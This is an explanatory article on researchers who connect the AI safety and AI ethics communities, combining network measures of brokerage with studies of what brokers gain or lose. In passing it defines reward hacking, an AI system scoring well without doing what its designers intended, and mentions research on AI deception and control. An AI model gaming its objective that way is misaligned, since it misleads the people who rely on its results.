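# Researchers who bridge AI safety and AI ethics: network position, influence and careers

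## Who are the AI safety and AI ethics communities, and what is a broker between them?

AI safety and AI ethics are research communities that study the harm artificial intelligence can do. AI safety researchers want to make advanced AI reliable and controllable, and to prevent catastrophes, including human extinction. AI ethics researchers study fairness, accountability, transparency and the social harms of AI systems already in use. The two groups publish at many of the same conferences and study some of the same problems, but they seldom write papers together. A small number of people work in both. Sociologists who study networks call someone who connects two groups a broker, and they have long debated whether the position helps or harms the person who holds it.

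The names can mislead, because "AI safety" in its ordinary sense would cover both communities. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) set out that sense in *What Is AI Safety?*: a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm caused by AI systems. An audit of a biased hiring tool would then count as safety research. They find this definition appealing but argue that it fits poorly with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their own field. "Safety" and "ethics" are better treated as names for two sets of people, with their own histories, meeting places and funders, than as names for two kinds of harm.

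### AI safety

The safety community began outside mainstream computer science. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the dangers of machines that improve themselves, founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000. In a 2003 paper, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the thought experiment of an AI that makes paperclips at the expense of everything else. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the field's technical agenda to a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which recast such worries as five problems engineers could work on. A system may cause damage as a side effect of its task, find a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted (known as reward hacking), do work too complex for people to supervise, act dangerously while learning by trial and error, or fail on inputs unlike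 those in its training.

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) argue in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* that several overlapping circles merged to form the AI safety community, an epistemic community whose members share values and ways of producing knowledge. The circles had formed around effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good; longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future; and the study of threats to humanity's survival. The paper opens with an imagined undergraduate who joins a student club, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, finds the web forums, takes a job building language models and reads safety papers from the forums in their spare time. It examines four parts of the community: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Funding sped up growth in 2022,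 when the Future Fund, a charity tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, paid for many of the community's organisations and projects. The community continued after FTX went bankrupt and the fund dissolved.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of practice for the field, uses the same study to warn about heavy reliance on trust and reputation and a possible monoculture of ideas. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left out the ethics community, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) point out in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that it still lacks an equivalent analysis. There is therefore no comparison for the picture of safety as a close-knit circle, and ethics may be just as close-knit.

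AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference devoted solely to it. Its papers go to general conferences on machine learning and language processing, and much of the work never appears there. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers who work mostly in AI companies and nonprofits, post their papers online before or instead of peer review, and debate them on two linked forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. They do this partly for speed, since even a fast conference takes months, and partly because they already know their audience. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, reported in 2023 that when safety researchers outside universities were asked why they avoided academic venues, they tended to answer, "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

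Much of the money for AI safety comes from donors with ties to effective altruism. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is also the main funder of Transformer. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives figures for technical safety, security and the training of new researchers: $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and over $1 billion expected in 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives best guesses for 2026 of $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation and $200 million for Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to wealthy donors.

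### AI ethics

AI ethics started from systems that people were already using. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, trace it to studies that documented discrimination in face analysis, search engines and health care, where one algorithm referred too few Black patients for treatment. According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers tend to see a failure as a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers see a social system that has encoded an old inequity and spread it. Ethics researchers therefore audit deployed systems and involve affected people in the design of new ones, a practice that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found almost completely absent from safety papers. Ethics researchers also do a good deal of mathematics, for instance on how much making an algorithm fairer reduces its accuracy.

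The AI ethics community has had two main conferences since 2018: the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). The programme chairs of FAccT (2026) counted a record 985 full submissions, up from 812 the year before. In its 2026 call for papers, FAccT invites work in "responsible, safe, ethical, and trustworthy computing" from fields including law, sociology and statistics, so its stated scope does not exclude safety research.

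Most papers on ethical topics appear outside the dedicated ethics conferences. Silva and Oduro used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that 65.8% of the ethics papers appeared at general machine learning and language conferences, compared with 97.1% of the safety papers. The other 63 of the 2,182 safety papers appeared at the three ethics conferences in the sample. Safety grew from 0.5% of all accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when it overtook ethics, which had stayed between 5% and 7% throughout. These figures classify papers by topic and don't show which community an author belongs to, so a paper on data privacy can count as ethics even if its author has no connection to FAccT.

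Foundations with broader social aims support work nearer to ethics. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* announced in autumn 2025 that ten American foundations, including Ford, Mozilla and the Omidyar Network, would spend that sum over five years on how AI affects democracy, education, culture, work and security. The whole five-year pledge is less than half of what one safety funder expected to commit in 2026, though it isn't directly comparable with safety grants because it covers more than research. Companies also fund the ethics side. FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy* defends corporate and philanthropic support as a way to keep the conference affordable, but acknowledges that it raises concerns about independence.

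### The distraction and scoping complaints

Roytburg and Miller describe two complaints that they think limit collaboration. One, which they call the distraction argument, comes from the ethics side. Its proponents argue that safety research uses limited money, talent and public attention on enormous but improbable disasters, and that this makes people whom AI systems harm today, disproportionately from marginalised groups, wait for justice until someone has dealt with the speculative risks.

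Critics differ in how strongly they hold this view. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) presents a moderate version. The organisation takes long-term risks seriously but objects to the outsized attention that superintelligence receives while existing models already need governing. Silva and Oduro go much further, arguing that the safety community's idea of catastrophe determines in advance whose suffering counts and leaves out harm to Black people. As an example, they quote Max Tegmark, a cofounder of the Future of Life Institute, who answered a question about dangers such as biometric surveillance by saying that once we are all extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter".

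Tegmark's remark is also the usual reply to the complaint, since extinction would end every other cause. The strength of that reply depends on how likely the catastrophe is, and on whether the two communities really draw on the same resources. On resources, the counts in *Whose Safety?* do not all support the complaint. Ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, keeping their share of a growing total even as safety research grew rapidly. Most published safety research is also not explicitly about catastrophe. Studies of models' inner workings, deliberate attacks on models to expose their faults, and training methods for alignment (getting a system to do what people intend) made up 72% of it, while control, deception, dangerous capabilities and biological risk together accounted for 28 papers. A study of a model's inner workings may still be motivated by concern about catastrophe.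 The complaint is strongest when it concerns the attention of legislators and newspapers, which conference papers are a poor way to measure.

The scoping argument, by contrast, is a criticism of ethics research. An engineer told that a model should be just or inclusive still has to decide what to change in its architecture or training, and the recommendation may not help. This criticism fits some ethics research better than the rest. Silva and Oduro found automated metrics in 68.5% of ethics papers, and engineers can compute fairness metrics. An ethics researcher might also answer that the intended remedy lies outside the model. If a public agency should not be using a tool at all, the remedy is regulation or a decision to stop using it.

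Roytburg and Miller do not judge between the two arguments, but suggest that both underlie the separation they measured between the communities. However, co-authorship data cannot show why people stay apart, and there are other possible explanations. Training in different methods, for example, could keep two people from writing together even if they agreed entirely about which harms matter. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in safety and ethics for *Studying People to Study AI*. They found that those with a technical focus collaborated across disciplines less often than the others and tended to place less value on research with human participants. They recruited mainly through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which draws both communities, so their respondents were probably more open to the other side than most researchers.

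### Brokers and the meanings of "bridging"

Suppose that Ines, a statistician, writes one paper with three members of a fairness group and another with two members of an alignment group. In a co-authorship network, each researcher is a point, and a line joins any two who have written a paper together. Each of Ines's papers connects everyone who wrote it, but no line runs directly between the two groups. Sociologists, following Ronald Burt, call such a gap a structural hole, and Ines is a broker because her ties span it. Her co-authors form six pairs of one fairness researcher and one alignment researcher, and the shortest path between each pair runs through her. Without her, the network would show no connection between the groups.

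Roytburg and Miller prefer co-authorship to citations because writing a paper together is a strong sign of active collaboration, though they acknowledge that it misses influence through reading. Co-authorship is also weak evidence of what each person contributed. Ines would be a broker even if she had joined both papers only to check the statistics and had no interest in either field, because the word describes only her position in the network. A bridging researcher, by contrast, is someone who does substantive work in both AI safety and AI ethics, whether or not a network measure identifies them. A philosopher who writes alone about algorithmic fairness and about losing control of AI is a bridging researcher despite having no co-authors.

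"Bridging" the divide can therefore mean having ties to both communities, as Ines does, or working on the problems of both, as the philosopher does. Some research on sociotechnical safety, which treats safety as a property of a system together with its users, institutions and social setting, may bridge the divide in the philosopher's way. The word can also mean arguing that the communities should work together, which someone firmly within one community can do without ever writing with a member of the other.

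Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh divide bridging slightly differently, into bridging communities, worldviews and problems. Ines is an example of the first and the philosopher of the third. Bridging worldviews means reconciling moral and political outlooks, which an advocate of uniting the communities might attempt or consider unnecessary. They focus on shared problems and expect that new communities may form around these. Only evidence about ties between researchers could confirm that prediction. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want the divide to close, as do Roytburg and Miller, who hold that a truly safe system must also be just. Some of the main measurements of the divide therefore come from advocates of closing it.

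One expectation is that someone in Ines's position gains influence, because she hears what the fairness group has found before anyone in the alignment group does, can combine what each knows, and may be needed by either group to reach the other. The competing expectation is that both sides marginalise her, because each takes her for a member of the other and doesn't think of her when it has a job to fill or a speaker to invite. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that open confrontation between the camps can crowd out mixed or uncertain positions, and Roytburg and Miller describe a "high social and professional cost" to crossing between them. Neither study followed the careers of people who had crossed.

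## Why should standing between two groups be an advantage?

The expectation that a broker gains influence comes mainly from Ronald Burt. In *Structural Holes and Good Ideas* (2004), he argued that people who stand near structural holes are more likely than others to have good ideas, meaning ideas that other people praise and value. Burt acknowledged that the idea was old. Adam Smith and John Stuart Mill had both written that contact with unfamiliar activities or ways of thinking improves the mind. Burt tied this benefit to a measurable position in a network and tested the claim on several hundred managers at an electronics company.

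### Why people in the middle see more

According to Burt, Kilduff and Tasselli (2012), in *Social Network Analysis*, people form groups with those they have the chance to meet, and they talk more often, and more persuasively, within their group than outside it. Over time, members come to hold similar views. They also tire of explaining themselves and develop a shorthand, so knowledge that any newcomer could once have followed becomes understandable only to insiders. Such information is "sticky", or hard to move to another group, and a structural hole lies where it stops moving. The people on either side may know that the others exist but concentrate on their own work, so two communities can share a conference and still have a structural hole between them.

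Burt then compares two people, James and Robert, who have seven contacts each. James's contacts all belong to one group and often talk to one another, so he will hear much the same opinion seven times. Robert's contacts come from three groups and have no ties to one another, so he will hear several conflicting opinions.

Burt and his co-authors divide Robert's advantage into breadth, timing and arbitrage. Breadth is the range of opinions and practices he can choose from or combine. Timing means he learns what one group is doing before most members of the other groups do. In trading, arbitrage means buying in one market to sell at a higher price in another. Here it means recognising that something familiar in one group would be valuable in another, and explaining it in terms the second group accepts.

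Standing between two groups can give someone an information advantage even in research, where people publish their findings and an alignment researcher can read fairness papers without knowing anyone who writes them. In a book chapter, Burt points out that people who hear information early have an advantage even when it eventually reaches everyone. Papers also leave out much of what colleagues tell one another, such as which approaches failed and which results nobody trusts. But safety researchers conduct many of their arguments on open forums, where outsiders can follow them, so a broker between safety and ethics probably gains less from hearing news first than from being able to translate it.

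The value of a translated idea depends on who receives it. Burt calls this "creativity as an import-export business". A method that the fairness group finds routine may seem like a discovery to the alignment group, and the fairness group's familiarity with it doesn't make it less useful to them. But if the alignment group sees no use for the method, Ines gains nothing by bringing it.

The advantage described so far is access to information. *Network Brokerage* (Kwon, Rondi and colleagues, 2020), a review of 170 studies, separates access from control. A broker uses control when she decides what to pass on and what to withhold, or plays contacts off against each other, as a buyer does with two sellers. Playing people off works only when they offer the same thing. A fairness group and an alignment group mostly offer different expertise, so Ines could hardly threaten to replace one with the other,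 though she could still influence which of their members meet and on what terms.

### Four levels of brokerage

Burt describes four levels at which a broker can create value. The simplest is to make people on each side aware of the other side's interests and difficulties. Burt thinks this matters because so much conflict in organisations comes from people misunderstanding the limits their colleagues work under. Ines might tell the fairness group that the alignment researchers study small models because no company will give them access to a large one. She might tell the alignment researchers that the fairness group works slowly because it has promised the people it studies a say in the results.

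At the next level, a broker transfers a practice. The broker has to see that something one group does would be useful to another, then explain it in terms the other group understands. For example, Ines could borrow the ethics community's practice of involving affected people in design and suggest that the alignment group recruit patients to help decide which errors a medical chatbot must never make. The group would probably be more receptive if she presented this as a way to specify the system's objective, since alignment researchers already regard that as their problem.

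Drawing an analogy is harder because the two groups appear unrelated. Suppose a city ranks families for emergency housing by how often they have called its helpline, so families who have given up calling fall to the bottom. Fairness researchers would see an injustice to people who have stopped expecting help. Ines might also see a resemblance to reward hacking, since the ranking does well on a stand-in for need while missing need itself. Burt warns that people who have spent a long time inside one group tend to resist such comparisons. They look for differences that let them say "our situation is different", and they can always find some.

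The highest level is synthesis, in which a broker combines elements from both groups into a belief or practice that neither had. Ines might design a test that detects when a system is gaming its score and also records who is harmed when it does. Her position in a co-authorship network would look the same at any of the four levels.

### Constraint and betweenness

Burt identifies brokers with a measure called constraint, which rises as a person's contacts have more and stronger ties to one another. Low constraint therefore means many structural holes. Burt and colleagues describe it informally as the percentage of a person's network time and energy that one group consumes. The usual formula is:

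c_i = Σ_j (p_ij + Σ_q p_iq p_qj)²

Here, i is the person and j is each of that person's contacts in turn. The share of i's total tie strength that goes to j is p_ij. Each contact other than j is q, so p_iq is i's share to q and p_qj is q's share to j. The product p_iq p_qj measures an indirect investment. If Ines gives a quarter of her time to Omar, and Omar gives half of his to Jo, then an eighth of Ines's time leads back to Jo through Omar. The calculation adds each contact's direct share to all the indirect ones, squares the total, and sums the squares over all contacts. Squaring gives extra weight to any contact who takes up a large share. Burt's original version also multiplied each square by a figure for how hard the contact would be to replace, but as Johnson and Sasson (2026) point out in *Reassessing Constraint’s Meaning*, almost all studies set that figure to 1.

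Suppose a researcher has four equally strong contacts, two in safety and two in ethics, and these contacts have no ties outside this network. Each direct share is 1/4. If the four contacts have no ties to one another, there are no indirect shares, and constraint is 4 × (1/4)² = 0.25.

If the two safety contacts have written together, and so have the two ethics contacts, each contact divides their ties equally between the researcher and one colleague. This adds an indirect share of 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, and constraint rises to 4 × (3/8)² = 0.5625. If all four contacts are tied to each other, each divides their ties equally among four people, and three indirect routes reach each contact. The indirect share is then 3 × (1/4 × 1/4) = 3/16, and constraint is 4 × (7/16)², or about 0.77.

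Linton Freeman introduced betweenness centrality, another measure of brokerage, in 1977. For each pair of other people in the network, it finds the fraction of the shortest paths between them that run through the person in question, then adds up these fractions. The researcher's four contacts form six pairs. If the contacts have no ties to each other, all six pairs are connected only through the researcher, whose betweenness is 6. If the two pairs of colleagues have written together, only the four pairs that cross between safety and ethics still depend on the researcher, and betweenness is 4. If everyone has a tie to everyone else, it is 0.

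In these cases the two measures agree, since betweenness falls as constraint rises. They differ when a second broker has also written with the same four people. Half of the shortest paths between the communities then avoid the first researcher, whose betweenness drops from 4 to 2. Constraint stays at 0.5625 if the calculation covers only ties among the researcher's own contacts, as Burt's did in the 2004 study. Betweenness is therefore the better measure of how replaceable a broker is.

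Betweenness can also reflect a person's position in the whole network, while constraint depends on the people near them. If a hundred safety researchers and a hundred ethics researchers are connected only through one person, 10,000 pairs between the groups depend on that person, who may have only a handful of co-authors.

Constraint also falls as the number of contacts grows, even when those contacts all know each other. Someone whose only paper has eight co-authors belongs to a closed group of nine and spans no structural hole. That person's betweenness is 0, but their constraint is about 0.44, lower than the 0.5625 of the researcher who connects two pairs in different communities. In a field where one paper can have a dozen authors, low constraint is therefore weak evidence of brokerage unless the analyst also checks how many contacts each person has.

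A broker can also score worse on both measures for bringing people together. Kwon and colleagues distinguish brokers who keep their contacts apart from those who introduce them. Ines has kept hers apart, perhaps without meaning to, by writing one paper with three fairness researchers and another with two alignment researchers. Her betweenness is 6, and with equal ties her constraint is about 0.51. If she had persuaded all five to write one paper with her, her betweenness would be 0 and her constraint about 0.65. She would have done more to connect the communities but would look less like a broker on both measures.

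### Burt's study of 673 managers

The managers in Burt's study ran the supply chain of a large American electronics company in 2001. In an online survey, Burt asked each of them for one change that would improve supply-chain management and whether they had discussed the idea with anyone. He also asked whom they talked to most often about supply-chain issues and how often those contacts talked to one another. The survey produced 455 ideas, and 455 managers answered the network questions. The company was full of structural holes. Of the 514 ties Burt counted among the 89 most senior people in the supply chain, only 15 directly connected managers in different business units.

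Two senior managers, who each led one of the company's largest units, rated the ideas without knowing whose they were. They judged, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much value each idea could generate if carried out well. An idea that a judge declined to rate counted as 0. One successful idea was to involve supply-chain managers in contract proposals before engineers committed the company to expensive suppliers. A request to finish some software changes that the manager's own team had worked on did badly. One judge explained that some ideas went unrated because they were "too local in nature, incomprehensible, vague, or too whiny".

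Burt rescaled constraint so that the highest possible score was 100, so his scores can't be compared with the raw figures above. Ideas from the least constrained group of managers received an average rating of 2.4, against 1.5 for the most constrained. Both judges dismissed 14% of the ideas from the first group and 43% of those from the second. Senior and better-educated managers also tended to have better ideas, but once Burt took constraint into account, neither rank nor education predicted an idea's value. Constraint and all the other factors together accounted for only 15% of the variation in ratings, so a manager's network was a poor guide to the quality of any particular idea.

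Managers with low constraint also did better in their careers. Burt estimated that a manager with a score of 10 had a 68% chance of winning a promotion or an above-average raise in the following year, compared with 28% for a manager with a score of 100. The average was 42%. Low-constraint managers were also about twice as likely as the average manager to receive the top evaluation two years running. The link with pay depended on rank. After adjusting for factors such as age, education and location, Burt found that each additional point of constraint went with a salary $688 lower among directors and vice presidents and $221 lower among senior managers. There was no clear link in the two lowest ranks. Burt argued that senior managers have more use for knowing what is going on elsewhere because they largely define their own jobs.

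These are correlations. Burt mapped the network only once, so he could not rule out that managers whom the company already valued found it easier to make contacts in other units. Talent may also both attract contacts and produce good ideas. Burt tested this second possibility using the grades of 114 managers who had taken a company leadership course. The grades did not predict the value of their ideas once he controlled for constraint, although a course grade is a narrow measure of talent. Burt also insists that a network cannot itself cause success: "Networks do not act, they are a context for action."

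It is also unclear whether the link between constraint and success comes from structural holes. Johnson and Sasson simulated more than 80,000 plausible networks and found that differences in constraint came overwhelmingly from how many contacts people had and how evenly they divided their time among them. Ties among the contacts, which are what close a structural hole, contributed very little. They found the same when they repeated two earlier studies. They take no position on whether Burt's theory is true, but their result means that much of the evidence for it may only show that people with more contacts do better. In Burt's company, directors and vice presidents had 12.6 contacts on average, while the lowest-ranking managers had 3.4. Burt found that being a popular person to consult did not help predict salary or promotion once constraint was in the model. This only partly answers the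 concern, because constraint already reflects the number of contacts.

Burt also compared managers who had contacts in other business units with managers who connected separate groups inside their own unit. Those with contacts in other units more often received top evaluations, but the difference disappeared once Burt took constraint into account, so crossing an official boundary brought no extra benefit. If research works the same way, a safety researcher who connects two separate circles within AI safety might gain as much as one who connects safety to ethics, and with less trouble.

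Later research also complicates the idea that brokers succeed because information reaches them. Chicago Booth's *Neighbor Networks*, an account of Burt's subsequent work, explains that if access to information were the only reason, people should also benefit from having well-connected colleagues, who would pass on what they heard. Kwon and colleagues report that Burt looked for such second-hand benefits in several samples and found none beyond those of a person's own brokerage. Brokers may therefore benefit from practice in dealing with people who disagree, which a colleague can't do for them. However, Burt and colleagues describe research on a small recruitment firm, where recruiters in closed networks also performed well if they exchanged diverse information with their contacts. This suggests that a researcher could gain some of a broker's advantage within a single varied group.

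Kwon and colleagues conclude that brokers generally do well financially, with a few exceptions, but that the benefits depend on circumstances such as trust, and that in some settings the position hurts them. One clear difference here is who judges the brokers' ideas. Burt's managers worked for one company, whose leaders had reason to welcome ideas for coordinating its units. Burt acknowledges that the two judges might have favored such ideas because coordination was their own job. Nobody manages both AI safety and AI ethics or is responsible for making them work together. A paper that combines their methods has to satisfy reviewers, employers and funders who mostly belong to one side or neither.

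Even in the company, good ideas seldom led to action. Ten months after the survey, Burt gave the new head of supply-chain operations a list of 100 ideas, including the most highly rated and all those from senior people. As far as this person knew, only 16 of the 100 managers had tried to win support for their idea. Those with contacts in other groups were more likely to have tried. Most managers had discussed their ideas with close colleagues who already knew one another, so the ideas did not spread to other groups. Burt concluded that the company rewarded its brokers but remained as divided as before. A few brokers between AI safety and AI ethics could also prosper without bringing the communities closer.

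### Five brokerage roles

Neither constraint nor betweenness takes account of which groups people belong to. A researcher could score well on both by connecting two circles of alignment researchers who have never worked together. To find people who connect safety with ethics, an analyst has to add group membership. Gould and Fernandez (1989) showed how to do this in *Structures of Mediation*. They considered every case in which something, such as information, passes from one person to another through a broker, and sorted the cases by the groups of all three people, which gives five possible combinations. In the examples below, S stands for safety, E for ethics and L for law, and the broker is in the middle.

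| Role | Path | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | S → S → S | A safety researcher tells one alignment group about a training method that another alignment group has developed. |
| Gatekeeper | E → S → S | A safety researcher follows the work of fairness auditors and passes on to safety colleagues whatever seems useful. |
| Representative | S → S → E | A safety researcher explains the safety community's findings on reward hacking to a fairness group. |
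| Consultant, or itinerant broker | S → E → S | An ethics researcher who advises two alignment groups carries a result from one to the other. |
| Liaison | S → L → E | A lawyer who belongs to neither community passes a safety team's test results to ethics researchers. |

Each role describes a particular exchange, so one person can fill several in the same week. In these examples, only the gatekeeper, representative and liaison pass information across the divide between safety and ethics. The consultant also works across it, but passes information from one person in safety to another.

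Different roles may suit different levels of brokerage. In writing about people who bring research to practitioners, the William T. Grant Foundation suggests that gatekeepers are well placed to filter information because they speak the recipients' language and can judge what will matter to them. That would help a safety researcher transfer a practice from ethics. The foundation thinks liaisons may find it easiest to synthesise what specialists on each side know. Ines would be a liaison if statistics were her only community.

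The scheme is somewhat hard to apply to co-authorship. A joint paper has no direction, so the analyst can't tell a gatekeeper who brings ideas in from a representative who takes them out. Sorting everyone into safety or ethics also rules out liaisons, because a liaison needs a third group. Ines would have to be placed on one side, and her role would depend on which side the analyst chose.

Another difficulty is that brokers can arise by chance. According to LibreTexts' *Brokerage*, dividing any connected population into groups will produce brokers, even if the groups are random. Gould and Fernandez therefore proposed a statistical test that compares how often a person fills each role with how often they would in a simple null model, a network where ties form at random, regardless of group membership. In the textbook's example of ten organisations, the role counts of the two busiest brokers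 were not very different from what chance would produce.

The scheme also assumes that everyone belongs to exactly one group. That fits a safety researcher who sometimes talks to ethicists, but many bridging researchers may belong to both communities. Kwon and colleagues contrast Gould and Fernandez's broker, who has considerable freedom, with one David Krackhardt described in 1999. Krackhardt's broker is a full member of two close-knit groups and the only link between them, and must meet both groups' expectations at once.

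## When do go-betweens lose instead of gain?

Go-betweens find it hardest to meet both groups' expectations when the groups distrust each other. Kwon and colleagues write that when an organisation's networks are badly fragmented and its members think in terms of "us" and "them", people on both sides can doubt the loyalty of anyone who connects them, and the position can hurt whoever holds it.

Brokers can also lose out when the groups they connect are friendly. In *Bridges, brokers and boundary spanners in collaborative networks*, Long, Cunningham and Braithwaite (2013) reviewed 24 studies of networks whose members were trying to work together. In one study, of 182 work groups at an American telecommunications company, leaders who acted as go-betweens could become bottlenecks and lower productivity. In another, open-source software teams whose members also worked on other projects produced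 better software but less of it. A bridging researcher might therefore lose out because the two communities are hostile, or only because connecting them is hard work.

### Taking sides and refusing to

Fernandez and Gould, the sociologists who defined the five brokerage roles, later studied how those roles affected influence among organisations involved in American health policy. *A Dilemma of State Power* (1994) found that two of the roles, liaison and itinerant broker, gave government bodies influence only if those bodies stayed impartial. In both roles, the broker stands outside the groups it connects. For example, an agency that carries proposals between hospitals and insurers is useful as long as each side believes it is getting an accurate account of what the other wants. If the agency uses its influence to campaign for one outcome, both sides have reason to discount what it passes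 on, and it loses that influence.

Kwon and colleagues draw a similar lesson from other research. Brokers may lose power when people see them pursuing their own interests, and they can lose their good reputation if they fail to stay impartial. Some brokers therefore present themselves as neutral mediators.

An agency can stay neutral more easily than a researcher, because it can convene a meeting without saying who is right, while a researcher's job includes judging which claims are true. Ines could stay neutral by checking the statistics of both groups. The philosopher who works on both communities' problems will probably have to take a side at some point by saying which problems deserve more attention.

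The impartiality condition also applied to brokers who were outsiders. A gatekeeper openly belongs to the group that receives the information, so nobody expects a gatekeeper to be impartial. A safety researcher who introduces other safety researchers to an auditing method from ethics may need their trust much more than a reputation for neutrality.

People who publicly give both sides a hearing can also lose by it. In *Political Discourse on Social Media*, Garimella, De Francisci Morales and colleagues (2018) used ten collections of tweets to measure what happened to Twitter users who shared news from both the left and the right. Four collections came from people active in arguments about gun control, health insurance or abortion, or on the night of the 2016 American election. A fifth held 2.6 billion tweets from about 677,000 people who had repeatedly retweeted presidential or vice-presidential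 candidates. The other five, on subjects such as *Game of Thrones* and food photographs, served as a comparison.

Each news site had a score from 0 to 1, equal to the share of its Facebook audience that identified as conservative. Garimella and colleagues averaged the scores of the sites that each user linked to. They called a user partisan if this average fell within a set distance of 0 or 1, and bipartisan otherwise, and repeated the analysis with six distances from 0.20 to 0.45. The average doesn't distinguish someone who shares two links scored 0.1 and two scored 0.9 from someone who shares only centrist news, because both average 0.5. But bipartisan users generally drew on a wider spread of sources than partisans did, so most were not sharing only centrist news.

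On the political topics, partisan users had a higher PageRank, a measure of centrality that is higher for people whose followers are themselves well followed. Their contacts also had more ties to one another. A larger share of their tweets earned at least one retweet, although this difference was smaller. Garimella and colleagues call the other users' disadvantage the "price of bipartisanship".

Garimella and colleagues also studied users who followed sources from both sides but shared news from only one. They call these users gatekeepers, though unlike Gould and Fernandez's gatekeepers, these users did not pass outside ideas on. Gatekeepers had above-average centrality, so reading the other side's news did not hurt their position in the network the way sharing it hurt bipartisan users. Partisans were still more central, and Garimella and colleagues suggest that political communities may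 reward members for not following opponents at all. The researchers could not tell whether gatekeepers were open-minded or were watching the other side to attack it.

The study doesn't show that sharing from both sides lowered anyone's centrality. Retweets measure approval, which is a poor guide to whether a message was right or changed anyone's mind. The gatekeepers are still a useful comparison for AI research. A safety researcher who reads every important fairness paper but publishes only with safety colleagues would gain information from both communities while looking loyal to one. This person would not appear as a broker in a co-authorship network.

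### Open-source developers with too many projects

Go-betweens can lose status even when the groups they connect are not rivals. In *Do Connections Always Help?*, Sullivan and Stewart (2017) studied Advogato, a website for open-source developers with over 5,000 members and about 1,100 projects. Members gave one another public ratings of observer, apprentice, journeyer or master. The official criteria were skill, dedication and influence on important projects, but in a community of that size, few members could have known most of the others' work.

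Sullivan and Stewart analysed 13 snapshots of the site, taken about a month apart. They linked any two developers who shared a project and measured brokerage as 1 minus constraint, so a high score means many structural holes. They used the score from one snapshot to predict ratings in the next. Their models accounted for how many projects and contacts each developer had, how long they had been on the site, and whether they had worked with the person rating them.

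Developers with more structural holes in their networks were less likely to receive a rating, and the ratings they received tended to be lower. The effect was modest. The estimates imply that a developer at the top of the brokerage scale received ratings at a rate about 16% lower than a similar one at the bottom, while each step up in existing rank roughly doubled the rate.

The effect of brokerage also depended on rank. Moving from the bottom of the brokerage scale to the top would reduce an apprentice's rate of being rated by about a third and a journeyer's by about a sixth, but would make almost no difference to a master's. The level of the ratings followed a similar pattern. When Sullivan and Stewart let the effect vary with rank, they found no clear penalty for developers of average rank, but they did find one for those below.

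Their explanation is that brokerage blurs a person's identity. Members who can't judge a developer's work directly look at who the developer works with. Someone who works only on databases looks like a database programmer, while someone who divides their time between a database, a game and a printer driver is hard to categorize. Other members may overlook this person or assume that anyone spread so thinly can't be much good at any of it, whereas they already know what a master is good at.

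The assumption may sometimes be correct. Sullivan and Stewart had no objective measure of skill, so they could not rule out that brokers contributed less to each project and deserved their lower ratings. They also inferred the confusion from the pattern of ratings rather than asking members what they thought.

Fleming and Waguespack found in *Brokerage, Boundary Spanning, and Leadership in Open Innovation Communities* that future leaders of similar communities first made strong technical contributions and then brought their communities together. Together with the Advogato results, this suggests that it matters when in a career someone starts to bridge. A professor with a long record in computer security who begins to write about fairness is like a master. A doctoral student with one alignment paper and one fairness paper is closer to an apprentice, and a hiring committee may wonder which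 field the student belongs to.

### Scientists who cross fields

Research on interdisciplinary science is a closer comparison, because its subjects are academics and the fields they combine are usually strangers rather than enemies. Leahey, Beckman and Stanko (2015), in *Prominent but Less Productive*, studied 854 scientists attached to 52 American research centres, along with about 32,000 of their articles. They scored each article by the mix of fields in its references:

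I = 1 − Σ_ij s_ij p_i p_j

Here, p_i and p_j are the shares of the references from fields i and j, and s_ij is the similarity of the two fields, based on how often papers cite both. The sum covers every pair of fields, including each field paired with itself, which has a similarity of 1. If an article takes half its references from each of two fields with a similarity of 0.8, as two branches of engineering might have, its score is 1 − (0.25 + 0.25 + 2 × 0.25 × 0.8) = 0.1. If the similarity is only 0.1, the score is 0.45.

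Scientists with higher interdisciplinarity scores published less, but other researchers cited their work more. Leahey and colleagues compared a scientist at the 80th percentile of interdisciplinarity with one at the 20th. The more interdisciplinary scientist would publish 24 articles instead of 26 and receive 297 citations instead of 253. But publishing less also reduces citations, and after including that indirect loss, they found that the overall effect of interdisciplinarity on citations was slightly negative. They did not examine whether publishing less but being cited more helped or hurt anyone's chances of tenure.

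Most of the lost productivity seems to come from doing the research itself. Scientists who kept the same collaborators lost less, which suggests that people from different fields learn to work together. In a small survey about 68 papers, respondents reported that communication was somewhat less clear and more difficult on the more interdisciplinary papers, though the statistical evidence was weak. In *Interdisciplinary research may lead to increased visibility but also depresses scholarly productivity*, a summary of the published version, Leahey (2017) again concluded that the largest hurdle comes while researchers plan, coordinate and conduct their research.

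Peer review appeared to be less of an obstacle. Leahey and colleagues examined 711 articles from two journals and found no link between how interdisciplinary an article was and how long it spent under review. This is limited evidence, since the journals had accepted all 711 articles and differed little in interdisciplinarity. But among working papers the team also examined, those that journals later published were, if anything, more interdisciplinary than those still unpublished.

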